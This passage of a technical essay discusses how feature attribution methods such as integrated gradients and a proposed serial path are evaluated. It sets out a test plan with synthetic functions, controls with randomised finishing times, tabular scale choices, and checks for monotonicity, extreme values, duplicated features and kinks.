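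The results also depend on how we delete a feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that for a linear model, the plain gradient can give the best possible ranking under both measures. For $F = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5) with a baseline of zero, every path method gives scores of 2 and 5. If deletion resets features to zero, removing the second feature first lowers the output fastest. But if deletion lowers each feature by the same amount, removing the first feature first works better because its weight is larger. The plain gradient then ranks the features better than the path methods do, even though nobody disputes how to divide a linear function.

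Even when a few highly ranked pixels restore the model's confidence, the model may be reaching its answer in a different way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that these measures don't check whether the model uses the same internal computation on the altered image as on the original.

Correlation takes the size of the scores into account, but it still compares them with the effect of removing features, which serial scores aren't meant to measure. Similarly, Murphy and Shrestha point out that tests that replace features favour methods that calculate their scores by replacing features.

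### A fair test of the serial path

A good test would start with functions whose scores we can calculate exactly, such as products, powers of sums and logistic curves. Researchers could train networks on data from these functions, with strongly correlated features, and compare each network's scores with the exact scores for the same path. If the serial scores were much less accurate than the straight-line scores, the serial path would be passing through regions where the network had learned little.

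The next stage would use ordinary image classifiers and models of tabular data. Every method should use the same baseline and number of gradient steps, and researchers should report the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. A useful control would keep the serial path's finishing times but assign them to features at random. If the control did equally well, finishing small displacements first would not explain any improvement over the straight line.

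For tabular data, the test should use several scales, including the original units, standard deviations, percentile ranks and a scale that an expert chooses in advance. Researchers should report all the results, because choosing the best scale afterwards would give the serial path an unfair advantage.

Four further checks would cover its known strengths and weaknesses:

1. **Monotonicity.** Train a credit model whose estimated risk can't fall as missed payments rise, then add a missed payment and see whether that feature's score falls. The serial score shouldn't fall, so the useful result is how often and how far the straight-line score does.
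2. **Extreme values.** Multiply the largest displacement by ten. The other features' serial scores should stay the same, while the changes under integrated gradients would show how much this protection matters in practice.
3. **Duplicated features.** Test exact copies separately from features that someone has split into parts. In the cube example, suppose the model uses the average of two copies of the first feature. The second feature's serial score stays at 4. If two columns of 2.5 replace the first feature's 5, it rises to 9. Under integrated gradients it stays at 36 in both cases.
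4. **Kinks.** Add a little noise to the baseline and compare different ways of writing the same function. Large changes in the scores would show that the path often runs along kinks, as it does for the minimum of two features.

The serial path would gain support if it beat both the straight line and the randomised finishing times on new data, using a scale that researchers had fixed beforehand. The improvement should appear in measures that use the size of the scores as well as their order. The serial path would also gain support if the straight line failed the first two checks often and by a large margin, provided the serial scores remained stable under baseline noise.

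The case for the serial path would be weaker if its advantage disappeared under another reasonable scale, or if randomised finishing times did just as well. Frequent reversals under tiny noise would be a more serious problem, because users couldn't rely on the explanation of even a single prediction.
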